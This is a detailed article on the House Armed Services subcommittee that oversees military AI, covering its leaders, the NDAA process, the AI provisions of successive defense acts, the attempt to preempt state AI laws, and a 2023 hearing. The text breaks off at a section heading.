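# The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation and military AI

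## The subcommittee, its chairs and how it writes defense law

The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (CITI) is one of seven standing subcommittees of the Armed Services Committee in the US House of Representatives. Its members, ten Republicans and nine Democrats in the 2025–26 Congress, oversee how the Department of Defense (called the Department of War in many official documents since late 2025) develops and buys artificial intelligence. They also oversee its cyber forces, computer networks and research programs. They question officials at hearings, and each year they draft part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Their draft goes to the full committee, then to the House, then into a negotiation with the Senate, and it can be rewritten or dropped at every stage.

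### What the subcommittee oversees

Rule 4 of the House Armed Services Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Armed Services* (2026), which members adopted on January 15, 2025, divides jurisdiction over the Pentagon among the subcommittees. The subcommittee covers both "policy" and "programs and accounts" for artificial intelligence, cyber security, cyber operations and forces, information technology, and science and technology. It covers only policy for software buying, the electromagnetic spectrum and electromagnetic warfare.

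The rule defines policy as statutes, regulations, directives and other institutional guidance, and programs and accounts as acquisition and modernization programs and their funding lines. So on AI the subcommittee can take up both a Pentagon directive and the budget line for the system the directive governs. On electromagnetic warfare it can write the policy, but the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces has jurisdiction over the aircraft that do the jamming.

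AI often crosses these boundaries. A self-piloting fighter is an aircraft program, so it too falls to Tactical Air and Land Forces. Ships and bombers go to Seapower and Projection Forces, nuclear command and control to Strategic Forces, and military intelligence to Intelligence and Special Operations. When Representative Pat Harrigan sought a report on using AI software to approve military building projects, the House Armed Services Committee listed his amendment under the Readiness subcommittee.

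The full committee also keeps several subjects for itself, including ongoing military operations, the organization of the Department of Defense, acquisition policy and export controls. A dispute over how commanders use AI in a current war therefore formally belongs to the full committee. It may also legislate on anything it has assigned to a subcommittee.

### From Emerging Threats to CITI

In 2017 no subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee was clearly responsible for AI. The committee's record for 2017–18 lists a Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, which handled special operations forces, counter-terrorism, homeland defense, science and technology, and cyber operations. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired it. When Democrats took the House in 2019, Jim Langevin of Rhode Island became chairman and Stefanik became ranking member, the title for the minority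 party's leader on a panel. The committee added intelligence to the subcommittee's portfolio and renamed it the Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities.

The subcommittee held 32 meetings and hearings in 2019–20, more than any other, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *House Report 116-709*. Its written jurisdiction still did not mention AI.

In February 2021 the committee split the panel in two. Ruben Gallego of Arizona led Intelligence and Special Operations, and Langevin led the Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems. Defense One's *House Lawmakers Split Oversight of Cyber, Intel* (2021) reported that the committee expected the split to bring more attention to both areas. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith, Langevin Announce New Subcommittee for the 117th Congress*, Langevin and Adam Smith of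 Washington, then chairman of the full committee, likewise said they wanted "a more targeted focus" on fast-moving technology. The House Armed Services Committee's *Report on the Activities of the Committee on Armed Services* (2022) confirms that the jurisdiction of Langevin's subcommittee now named AI.

After Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, the panel took its present name in early 2023. The initials CITI fit both names, which probably explains why secondary accounts mix them up. The House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of War* (2023), its transcript of February 9, 2023, uses the new name, but Breaking Defense's *Who's Who in Defense* (2025) was still using the old one in August 2025. The portfolio barely changed, though information operations, part of the 2021 jurisdiction, belongs to the intelligence panel under the 2025 rules.

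| Congress | Name of the panel | Chair | Ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Elise Stefanik (R) | Jim Langevin (D) |
| 2019–20 | Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Jim Langevin (D) | Elise Stefanik (R) |
| 2021–22 | Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems | Jim Langevin (D) | Elise Stefanik (R), then Jim Banks (R) from May 17, 2021 |
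| 2023–24 | Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Mike Gallagher (R), then Don Bacon (R) from late April 2024 | Ro Khanna (D) |
| 2025–26 | Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation | Don Bacon (R) | Ro Khanna (D) |

The subcommittee's ranking member changed in 2021 for reasons unrelated to technology. House Republicans removed Liz Cheney from their leadership over her criticism of Donald Trump, Stefanik took Cheney's post, and Banks replaced Stefanik as ranking member, according to Roll Call's *Nunes departure prompts GOP reshuffling on Armed Services* (2022).

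### The leaders and their views on AI

Langevin led the panel from January 2019 until he retired from Congress in January 2023. His clearest position on AI was about who should run it. In December 2021 the Pentagon had created the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), which absorbed three existing offices for AI, data and digital services. The CDAO's office first appeared before Congress at a subcommittee hearing on May 18, 2022, whose transcript was published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Information Technology, Digital Developments, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Langevin welcomed the new post there, arguing that data, AI and network resilience were "too vital to be foisted onto a single official's already full plate". That official was the Chief Information Officer, who had held most of these duties. Langevin also pointed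 out that each military department had its own chief information officer but no natural counterpart for the CDAO, and he warned that the services can quickly obstruct good work done at headquarters. Banks, his Republican counterpart, called the new post "a wise move" whose value would take months to show.

Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the subcommittee from early 2023 to April 2024. At his first hearing he set out three questions for it, and the one that bears on AI asked which technologies matter most for winning a future war and what keeps the Department from adopting them quickly, "particularly commercial technologies". He did not single out AI. His concern was speed, and he tied it to the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. (He later went to work for Palantir, a defense software company.)

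Don Bacon of Nebraska became chair in the last days of April 2024, though secondary accounts are vague about the exact date. Inside Defense reported that Gallagher's resignation from the House took effect on April 19 and that the chair was vacant until Mike Rogers of Alabama, the chairman of the full committee, named Bacon. A list of press releases that accompanies the House Armed Services Committee's *Rogers Opening Statement at Hearing on DoD's FY25 Budget Request* places the announcement after an item about an April 19 news story and before the April 30 budget hearing. Rogers kept Bacon in the post for the next Congress, in a list released on January 7, 2025, according to Bertuca (2025), in *House Armed Services Committee GOP roster announced*.

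Bacon had specialized in electronic warfare, intelligence and reconnaissance in the Air Force. When he was appointed, he promised to "work to advance artificial intelligence and emerging technologies", which he called vital on future battlefields. When he returned as chairman, he said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the military should get new technology "at commercial speeds and scale".

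Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, has been ranking member since the start of 2023. The evidence for his early view is secondhand and comes from Gallagher, who told the February 2023 hearing that he, a conservative, and Khanna, a progressive, both believed the Department could do better at innovation. That statement is about adopting technology and does not show what limits either man would have put on AI in weapons.

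### How a provision becomes law

The yearly cycle starts with hearings, including several posture hearings, where officials defend their programs and budget request. The hearings directly inform the bill. For example, the formal subject of the May 2022 session was the NDAA for fiscal year 2023. Congress names each act for the fiscal year it covers, and it passed the FY2023 act in December 2022. Under the committee's rules, witnesses must submit written testimony 48 hours ahead, and each member gets five minutes to question them before anyone has a second turn. The subcommittee may vote to subpoena a witness, but only if the chairman of the full committee agrees.

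Staff then turn the members' priorities into a subcommittee print, which the committee also calls a "mark." It contains the draft sections and report language that the subcommittee contributes to the House bill. The staff work for both parties. At the House Armed Services Committee's nineteen-minute *Organizational Meeting for the 118th Congress* (2023), Rogers said this arrangement was unique to his committee and boasted that in eleven Congresses he had never seen anyone offer an amendment to its rules.

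The full committee then holds a markup, where all its members debate and amend the text. The subcommittee loses control of its material at this stage, since members of other panels can change its sections and, under Rule 6, a majority of the full committee can take a measure away from a subcommittee. Most amendments pass in bulk. At the markup of September 1, 2021, the House Armed Services Committee (2021) gathered proposals in the subcommittee's area into a single package. The package included Langevin's proposal for a plan on how the Pentagon's testing office would support a center of excellence for software and cyber testing.

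The bill then goes to the House floor. Any representative can propose an amendment, but the Rules Committee, which party leaders control, decides which ones get a vote. Here too, members vote on many amendments in groups, often by voice, as the House Armed Services Committee's *FY25 NDAA Floor Amendment Tracker* shows.

The Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own bill. Its Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities cover some of the same subjects as CITI. The House panel dropped the name "Emerging Threats and Capabilities" in 2019, but the Senate panel still uses it, so an old reference to "Emerging Threats" can mean either chamber's subcommittee.

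Conference is the negotiation that merges the House and Senate bills, and it can be slow. For the FY2020 act, the Senate passed its bill in June 2019. In September the House substituted its own text and asked for a conference. The negotiators filed their agreed version on December 9, both chambers approved it within eight days, and the president signed it on December 20. In other years, including those of the FY2022 and FY2023 acts, the leaders of the two committees settled the text without a formal conference. Either way, the chairman and ranking member of each full committee have great influence at this stage. Those four, without the subcommittee's chairman, announced the end of talks on the FY2024 act in a statement that appears in the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *FY24 NDAA Resources* (2023). A section in the final law may have started in the subcommittee's print, in the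 Senate, or in these last negotiations, and the statute seldom shows which.

### Law, instructions and money

Three quite different things come out of this process, and news reports often run them together.

Sections of the act are legally binding. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY22 NDAA CITI Subcommittee Mark* includes a typical draft section. If Congress had enacted that text, it would have required the Secretary of Defense to run a five-year pilot program to move research projects into full-scale use, and to brief the committee on progress by the end of 2022.

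Directive report language appears in the report that the committee publishes with its bill, not in the statute. In it, the committee tells the Pentagon to brief it or send it a study by some date. The instruction has no legal force, but officials usually comply because the same members will write next year's bill. Report language is also the easiest way for a member to show interest in a subject. A count of AI "provisions" that includes it will overstate how much Congress legislated on AI.

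The NDAA authorizes spending, which in effect sets out what the armed services committees think a program should cost. The Pentagon can spend money only under an appropriations act, which the Appropriations Committee writes, so the subcommittee can authorize an AI program that appropriators then leave unfunded. The House gave its Army and Navy committees control of their own appropriations in 1885 and took it back in 1920, according to the Armed Services Committee's 2022 activities report.

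### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Members can also bring in ideas from outside, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission is the best example with ties to the subcommittee. Congress created it in the FY2019 NDAA to devise a strategy for defending the country against major cyberattacks, and it reported in March 2020. Gallagher co-chaired it with Senator Angus King of Maine, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. Langevin, who then chaired the House panel in charge of cyber policy, was also a member. The people who wrote the recommendations could therefore work them into the NDAA themselves.

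The House committee approved the FY2021 bill 56 to 0 on July 1, 2020, less than four months after the commission reported, and the House passed it three weeks later. President Trump vetoed the final version over other matters, but Congress overrode him on January 1, 2021. Many of the commission's recommendations became law, including a National Cyber Director in the White House. Smith and Langevin, who had both helped write the act, later wrote that it had "widely been touted" as the most significant cybersecurity law Congress had ever passed.

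Not every commission can be expected to do this, because few have had a co-chairman on each armed services committee and a member who chaired the relevant subcommittee. Congress also created a commission for AI in the FY2019 act, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI).

### The change of control in January 2027

Democrats won the House in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, when the committee and all its subcommittees will have Democratic chairs. Republicans also need a new leader on the subcommittee because Bacon, who announced in 2025 that he would not run again, is leaving Congress.

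Adam Smith, who chaired the full committee from 2019 to 2023, is seeking the post again. In his bid, he called for closer scrutiny of the Trump administration's military operations abroad (Sampson, 2026, *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*). The full committee oversees ongoing operations, so most of that work would happen outside CITI.

Khanna, as ranking member, is the natural candidate to chair the subcommittee, but seniority does not guarantee him the post, and he could prefer a different one. The committee may not choose a chair for some weeks. It organized on February 3 in 2021 and February 2 in 2023, but in 2025 Rogers named his subcommittee chairmen in the first week of January. Whoever takes over will start on the FY2028 bill almost immediately.

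## The AI provisions of the defense acts, 2018 to 2025

Most of the AI law that Congress has passed is in the NDAA. The FY2026 act alone has 37 sections on AI, according to *AGORA AI Governance Tracker Roundup 4*, a newsletter from ETO, a Georgetown University group that catalogs AI legislation. The subcommittee drafted some of this law, but much of it came from the Senate, other House committees or an outside commission.

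### Project Maven and Thornberry's reforms

In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to apply commercial image recognition to drone video. The military had far more footage than its analysts could watch, so the software was meant to pick out vehicles, people and buildings for them to check. Google supplied some of the software. A year later, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and on June 1, 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. Other companies took over the work.

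Two members of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Conaway and Liz Cheney, joined three other lawmakers in a letter to Google's chief executive. The five regretted the company's withdrawal but objected more strongly to its work with Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. The committee did not try to punish Google through the FY2019 act. The subcommittee, then called Emerging Threats and Capabilities, questioned Pentagon officials about their AI organization and spending at a hearing that December.

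The subcommittee had drafted its sections of the FY2019 act by the start of May, and the House passed the bill on May 24, a week before Google's decision, so the act's AI sections don't appear to be a response to that decision. The employees' protest was already public by then, however, and may have had some influence.

Mac Thornberry of Texas, who chaired the full committee from 2015 to 2019, had been working on the related problem that commercial technology firms found the Pentagon a slow and difficult customer. Much of his Acquisition Agility Act of 2016 went into the FY2017 act, which required new major weapons to have a "modular open system approach", meaning standard interfaces that let the Pentagon replace a sensor or software without going back to the original manufacturer. The rule does not mention AI, but it suits AI well because software goes out of date much faster than aircraft.

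Congress also made it easier in those years to use "other transactions", agreements that fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. But the subcommittee's draft for FY2019, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 5515—FY19 National Defense Authorization Bill* (2018), would have required a senior procurement official to justify in writing any follow-on deal above $100 million. Follow-on deals above $500 million would have required a decision by an under secretary and 30 days' notice to Congress.

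### The FY2019 act creates a commission

President Trump signed the FY2019 act on August 13, 2018, at Fort Drum, an Army base in the New York district of Elise Stefanik, who chaired the subcommittee. The American Institute of Physics called her the key lawmaker behind the provision that created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). She had introduced a separate bill for such a commission in March.

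Section 1051 of her own subcommittee's print would instead have had the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, review military uses of AI and report after 180 days and again after a year. Section 1051 of the enacted law kept the subject and the deadlines but assigned the review to an independent commission of 15 members. The leaders of six congressional committees chose 12 of the members, and the commission could send Congress proposals that the Pentagon had not approved.

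Eric Schmidt, who had been Google's chief executive, became chairman, and Robert Work, the founder of Project Maven, became vice chairman.

### Section 238 and its definition of AI

Section 238 of the same act required the Pentagon to develop AI and put it into operational use. The Secretary of Defense had a year to name a senior official to coordinate the work, according to Inside Global Tech's *NDAA Renewal Addresses Uses and Implications of AI in National Security Context* (2018), which misprints the section number as 2238. The Pentagon already had a candidate for the role, because on June 27, 2018 it had ordered the creation of a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center under its Chief Information Officer, according to Inside Global Tech's *Department of Defense*.

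The subcommittee had instead proposed an AI policy and oversight council under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Section 238 retains a little of this proposal. It requires the senior official to regularly convene colleagues from across the Department, for purposes described in nearly the same words as in the print.

The most widely used part of section 238 is its definition of AI, in subsection (g). The Congressional Research Service (2018) pointed out that the government had no official definition when Congress was drafting the act. Section 238 gave the Secretary of Defense a year to write one for the Department. In the meantime, it listed what AI "includes" for the purposes of that section only. Stanford Law School counts five definitions in the list, and a system that meets any one of them qualifies as AI.

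The table applies each of the five to two systems. One is a simple autopilot that holds an aircraft's height and heading with formulas that engineers wrote. The other is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, which learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text.

| What counts as AI under section 238(g) | Rule-based autopilot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| A system that works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or that learns from data | Arguable. It corrects for gusts by itself, but a pilot supervises it | Yes. It learns from data |
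| A system that solves tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Arguable. A human needs perception to hold a course, but the autopilot needs only sensors and a formula | Yes. It communicates |
| A system designed to think or act like a human, including neural networks | No | Yes. It is a neural network |
| Techniques, including machine learning, designed to approximate a cognitive task | Probably not | Yes |
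| A system designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots that plan, learn and decide | Arguable. It pursues a goal but does not learn or plan | Yes, if it runs as an agent that takes actions |

The language model easily qualifies, although Congress wrote the definition four years before ChatGPT. The autopilot is harder to classify, because a lawyer could argue that it works in "unpredictable circumstances". On that reading, the law covers a technology older than the digital computer. The definition therefore does a poor job of separating AI from ordinary automation. This weakness did little harm in a section about coordinating research, but it matters more when a later law uses the same words to impose duties on contractors.

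Congress adopted a second definition in the FY2021 act, now section 9401 of title 15 of the US Code. As Counsel Stack's *Definitions* reproduces it, AI is a machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that humans define. The system must also perceive its environment and turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis. A language model fits this definition fairly easily, but the simple autopilot probably does not, because engineers built its model of flight by hand.

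The older definition has remained in use alongside this newer one. The Advancing American AI Act, which Congress passed as part of the FY2023 NDAA, uses section 238(g). The FY2026 act uses the title 15 definition for its AI security policy (section 1512) and the section 238(g) definition for its contractor rules (section 1513), model assessments (section 1533) and committee on advanced AI (section 1535). A Senate amendment to the FY2027 bill, printed in the Congressional Record, also uses section 238(g).

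### How a recommendation became law

One NSCAI recommendation that became law concerned who should supervise the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Under the Pentagon's 2018 order, the center's director reported to the Chief Information Officer. Section 238 had called for a study of military AI, and the center asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, for an independent assessment. RAND reported in December 2019 that the center could not direct the military services or control their budgets, which limited its ability to spread AI across the Department.

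In March 2020 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress mostly followed this recommendation in section 232 of the FY2021 act, which raised the center's reporting line to the Deputy Secretary, one level lower than the commission wanted. Section 808 let the director award up to $75 million a year in contracts. The Pentagon later folded the center into the office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who at first also reported to the Deputy Secretary.

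NSCAI published recommendations every few months, some with draft legislation attached, so members had draft text before the House committee's markup on July 1, 2020. Thornberry's successor as chairman, Adam Smith, had also set up the Future of Defense Task Force in the full committee, led by Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, but it did not publish its report until September 2020, two months after the House had passed the FY2021 bill. The report called for an AI effort modeled on the Manhattan Project and recommended requiring every major weapons program to consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving money. Congress did not put that requirement in the FY2021 act.

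NSCAI wanted a steering committee on emerging technology, led jointly by senior defense and intelligence officials. Section 236 of the FY2021 act let the Secretary of Defense create such a committee but did not require it. The act's largest AI measure, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, coordinates civilian research and contains the title 15 definition of AI. It came from Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, the leaders of the House Science Committee, and had little to do with the armed services committees.

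### The acts for FY2022 to FY2025

NSCAI published its final report in March 2021 and closed that October. The FY2022 act reflected the report's general theme that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster. The act ordered a review of where AI could help, with performance targets, and a pilot program to build data collections for developing military AI.

The FY2023 act required a plan for using AI in cyber operations. Congress followed up with section 1542 of the FY2026 act, which requires a yearly check of whether AI spending matches the plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The Advancing American AI Act, which requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI, came from Senator Gary Peters of Michigan and the Senate's homeland security committee.

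The FY2024 act, passed in December 2023, was the first written after ChatGPT became popular. Section 1544 gave the Pentagon a long list of planning tasks, including setting a schedule for reviewing its 2018 AI strategy, issuing guidance on ethical use and algorithmic bias, and writing a plan for the use and security of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. The Pentagon also had to plan how to put commercial language models on classified networks. The section did not require it to buy or stop using any particular system, but later Congresses could ask to see the documents it had to write.

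Section 1542 of the same act required the CDAO, if funds were available, to create a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws, for the large general-purpose AI models that the Pentagon was bringing into its operations. The idea came from a bipartisan group of senators that included Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. The CDAO opened a public contest to find bias in language models in late January 2024, but that was only about five weeks after the president signed the act, so the office had presumably planned the contest already.

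Congress did less on AI in the FY2025 act. It gave the National Security Agency's AI Security Center a basis in law and asked for a roadmap for high-performance computing.

### Security of AI systems in the FY2026 act

President Trump signed the FY2026 act on December 18, 2025. Of the acts in this period, it shows the subcommittee's contribution most clearly, because the subcommittee's print and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary are both public. The print appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act*, and the Senate committee's proposals appear in its *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

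| Enacted section | What it requires | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | Pilot programs that use AI to maintain ground vehicles | Subcommittee print, section 1532 |
| 1512 | A security policy for the Pentagon's AI | Subcommittee print, section 1531 |
| 1513 | Security rules for AI contractors | Senate committee's bill |
| 1515 | AI content in yearly cybersecurity training | Subcommittee print, section 1512 |
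| 1533 | A team and a common method for assessing AI models | Senate committee's bill |
| 1534 | Isolated computing environments ("sandboxes") for AI experiments | Senate committee's bill |
| 1535 | A steering committee on advanced AI | Both chambers' bills, but not the subcommittee print |

Section 1512 is the subcommittee's most important AI contribution to the act. The enacted text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a Department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), jailbreaks (tricks that get around its safeguards), and model theft through repeated queries. A report to the armed services committees was due by August 31, 2026, and had to assess, among other things, the risk from unauthorized AI software,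 including models from hostile countries.

Much of this repeats word for word what the subcommittee wrote in June 2025, including a mistake. Both the subcommittee's print and the law cite the title 15 definition as section 5001 of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, but the definitions are in section 5002, which a bill from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu cites correctly. The mistake is harmless because the US Code reference beside it is right.

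The negotiators cut one substantial part of the subcommittee's proposal, a requirement that the Pentagon keep an "AI software bill of materials" wherever its rules already required one for ordinary software. It would have listed every component and code library in an AI application, so that officials who learned of a flaw in a library could quickly find every AI system that used it.

Section 1513 came from the Senate and goes further because it extends to private companies. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) orders a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires, and directs the Secretary to put those standards into procurement rules. They cover a model's source code, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves). Contractors would have to protect the most capable systems in a similar way to the government's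 own national security systems.

The Secretary must weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section requires a progress report after 180 days but sets no deadline for finishing the framework. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 summary mistakenly says that the section 1512 policy must cover counterfeit parts and data poisoning and build on existing frameworks. Those requirements are in section 1513.

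### Model assessment and advanced AI

Section 1533 also began in the Senate committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) contains the enacted text, which requires the Pentagon to set up a team led by the CDAO by June 1, 2026. The team has until June 2027 to write a common method for judging AI models. The method must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The Pentagon must then use it to assess all its "major" AI systems by the start of 2028.

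The definition of "major" leaves out systems with few users, however dangerous their errors. A system must have at least 500 users in the Department each year and must be part of, or materially affect, an important information system. That would cover a popular chatbot or a large logistics program, but not a targeting tool that 200 specialists use.

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, doubts that the Pentagon will carry out the assessments in the spirit of the law. He points to its AI Acceleration Strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also creates a board to remove whatever slows AI down. His doubt seems reasonable, because section 1533 lists the topics the assessment method must cover but lets the Department decide what counts as passing, and it does not require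 officials to withdraw a model that performs badly.

Section 1535 requires an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to be set up by April 1, 2026, to prepare policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it jointly. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) lists its members, who include the military services' second-ranking officers. In effect, Congress required for advanced AI a kind of body that it had left optional in 2020.

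AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the committee to forecast AI progress, study what adversaries are doing and propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical". The committee must also examine whether people can override the systems. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, so it should arrive in the first weeks of the new Democratic House. The unclassified part will be open to the public. The law does not define AGI, but according to Kraus, an earlier version of the bill defined it as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence in most cognitive tasks.

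Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the U.S. Senate's *119 S2604 IS*, a bill of July 31, 2025. The final section combines section 1626 of the Senate's defense bill with section 235 of the House's, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. ARI is an advocacy group that says it helped shape both versions, so it has an interest in this account, but the section numbers are easy to check. Section 235 was not in the subcommittee's print, so it must have entered the House bill by another route.

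The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* presents the training requirement, the sandboxes and the AGI policy together as achievements of the act. It does not show what the subcommittee did, so readers have to compare the drafts to find out.

### The attempt to override state AI laws

In November 2025, while the leaders of the two armed services committees were settling the final text, House Republican leaders tried to add a provision that had almost nothing to do with defense. It would have preempted state AI laws, meaning that federal law would stop states from enforcing them. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the majority leader, said they were looking for support for it. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that Trump endorsed the idea the next day. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill,"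 Trump wrote, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would let China catch up.

Supporters had already lost that summer, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had led the effort to include the ban, which state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators opposed. In November Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the new proposal a "poison pill", meaning an addition that could cause the whole bill to fail. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, said there was "no argument to be made" that it had anything to do with defense.

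Scalise conceded in early December that the defense bill was not the best place for the measure. The text that the House Armed Services Committee released on December 7 omitted it. MeriTalk reported that it had drawn strong resistance from both parties.

Judging by the votes, the leaders probably gave way because a provision that drove Democrats away, and that some Republicans also disliked, put the whole act at risk. Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed 60 votes to end debate, so they could not pass a defense bill without Democrats. In September the House had passed its own version by only 231 to 196, but the negotiated text passed by 312 to 112 in the House and 77 to 20 in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

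The subcommittee had no part in this. Its print contained nothing on state AI laws, which are outside its jurisdiction, and it had no formal way to keep a provision on them out of the final text. Party leaders could bring up a subject weeks before the final vote even though the armed services committees had drafted nothing on it, but the need for votes from the other party kept them from adding it to the act. On December 11, a week before he signed the defense act, Trump instead issued an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

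## Hearings on how the Pentagon adopts AI

The subcommittee can write a deadline into a defense act, but members mostly have to ask the Pentagon whether it met the deadline. They do so every spring at posture hearings, and on July 18, 2023, they also held a broader hearing, "Man and Machine: Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield".

### The hearing of July 18, 2023

Three witnesses testified, none of them a Pentagon official. Alexandr Wang was the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which labels data for training AI. Klon Kitchen was a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and Haniyeh Mahmoudian was an ethicist at DataRobot, which sells AI software.

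Four months earlier, Elon Musk and many AI researchers had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Mike Gallagher, then the subcommittee's chairman, opposed a pause. The defense news site C4ISRNET quoted him as saying in his opening statement that the United States "must not 'pause'". The line is missing from the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), so it probably comes from a prepared text. At the hearing, he argued that the Chinese Communist Party would "likely use that technology for evil" if it won the competition, whereas free countries at least had a chance of using it for good. Musk had told him and Ro Khanna, the ranking member, a week earlier that China was on "Team Humanity", but Gallagher was not persuaded.

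His argument works against a pause by the United States alone, but it is weaker against one that both the United States and China accept and can check. Musk's view supports a joint pause, since he thought China had as much to fear from uncontrollable AI as the United States did. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, put that view to Wang, who replied that China had used the last generation of AI to build facial recognition and suppress the Uyghurs. That is good evidence of how the Chinese government treats its own people, but little evidence of whether it would accept limits on systems that neither country could control.

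Wang also said that China was spending three times as much on AI as the US government, while Khanna said that China was spending ten times as large a share of its military budget on AI. The two figures are compatible, since Wang put AI at 1 to 2 percent of China's military budget and 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the American one, which is roughly three times larger. Two other members repeated the comparison, and nobody asked Wang how he knew what China's military spends on AI.

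Mahmoudian said that slow procurement is especially harmful with AI because the data changes and a tool can be obsolete by the time it arrives. She suggested a standard evaluation procedure. Wang wanted the Pentagon to make more use of two faster routes: the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys and adapts commercial technology, and Tradewinds, an online marketplace run by CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. When William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked him to send detailed suggestions, Wang replied in writing with one sentence promising to work with Keating's office.

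Wang's main complaint was that the Pentagon wasted data it could use to train AI. Before a model can learn to recognize a tank, people usually have to mark the tanks in a large number of images. According to Wang, the Pentagon rarely labeled its data this way, because staff overwrote the hard drives from its equipment or left them in closets. He wanted the data in one central repository, labeled and ready for AI. His complaint is believable, but his figure for the Pentagon's data output, 22 terabytes a day, is implausibly low. The Department has thousands of aircraft, ships and cameras, and one of the largest hard drives then on sale could hold that much.

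Members from both parties asked about ethics. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, but Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called them "real top-level stuff". Mahmoudian wanted to train staff to apply them to their own projects, and Wang wanted testing to become a standard part of procurement. Neither described a test that a system would have to pass. When Gaetz asked Wang for the core principles of such testing, Wang again replied in one sentence, promising to help build a "comprehensive, risk-based" framework.

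Human control came up late and incidentally, in an exchange about AI doctors. Mahmoudian said that people, not AI, should make lethal decisions. Gaetz objected that human oversight would limit how widely anyone could deploy the technology. She answered that common standards would make deployment easier because the same process would apply to every use. She is right about approving a system before use, but she does not address the harder part of his objection, that requiring a person to approve each strike takes time however good the standards are.

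Nobody asked who would be responsible if an AI system picked the wrong target, or how the military would count the civilians it harmed. Nobody mentioned Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Members also did not raise an audit published the month before by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. C4ISRNET reported that GAO found the Pentagon lacked "comprehensive department-wide guidance for AI acquisitions" and warned that the services might buy AI that did not meet their needs. The witnesses wanted the Pentagon to buy faster, but GAO's finding suggests that the Pentagon also needed a better understanding of what it was buying.

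Khanna asked about artificial general intelligence, which Musk had predicted would arrive within five or six years. Wang called the concept ill-defined and said that talk of timelines often distracts from the present. Kitchen and Mahmoudian called the forecast "aspirational". But in December 2025, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the subject.

### Four posture hearings

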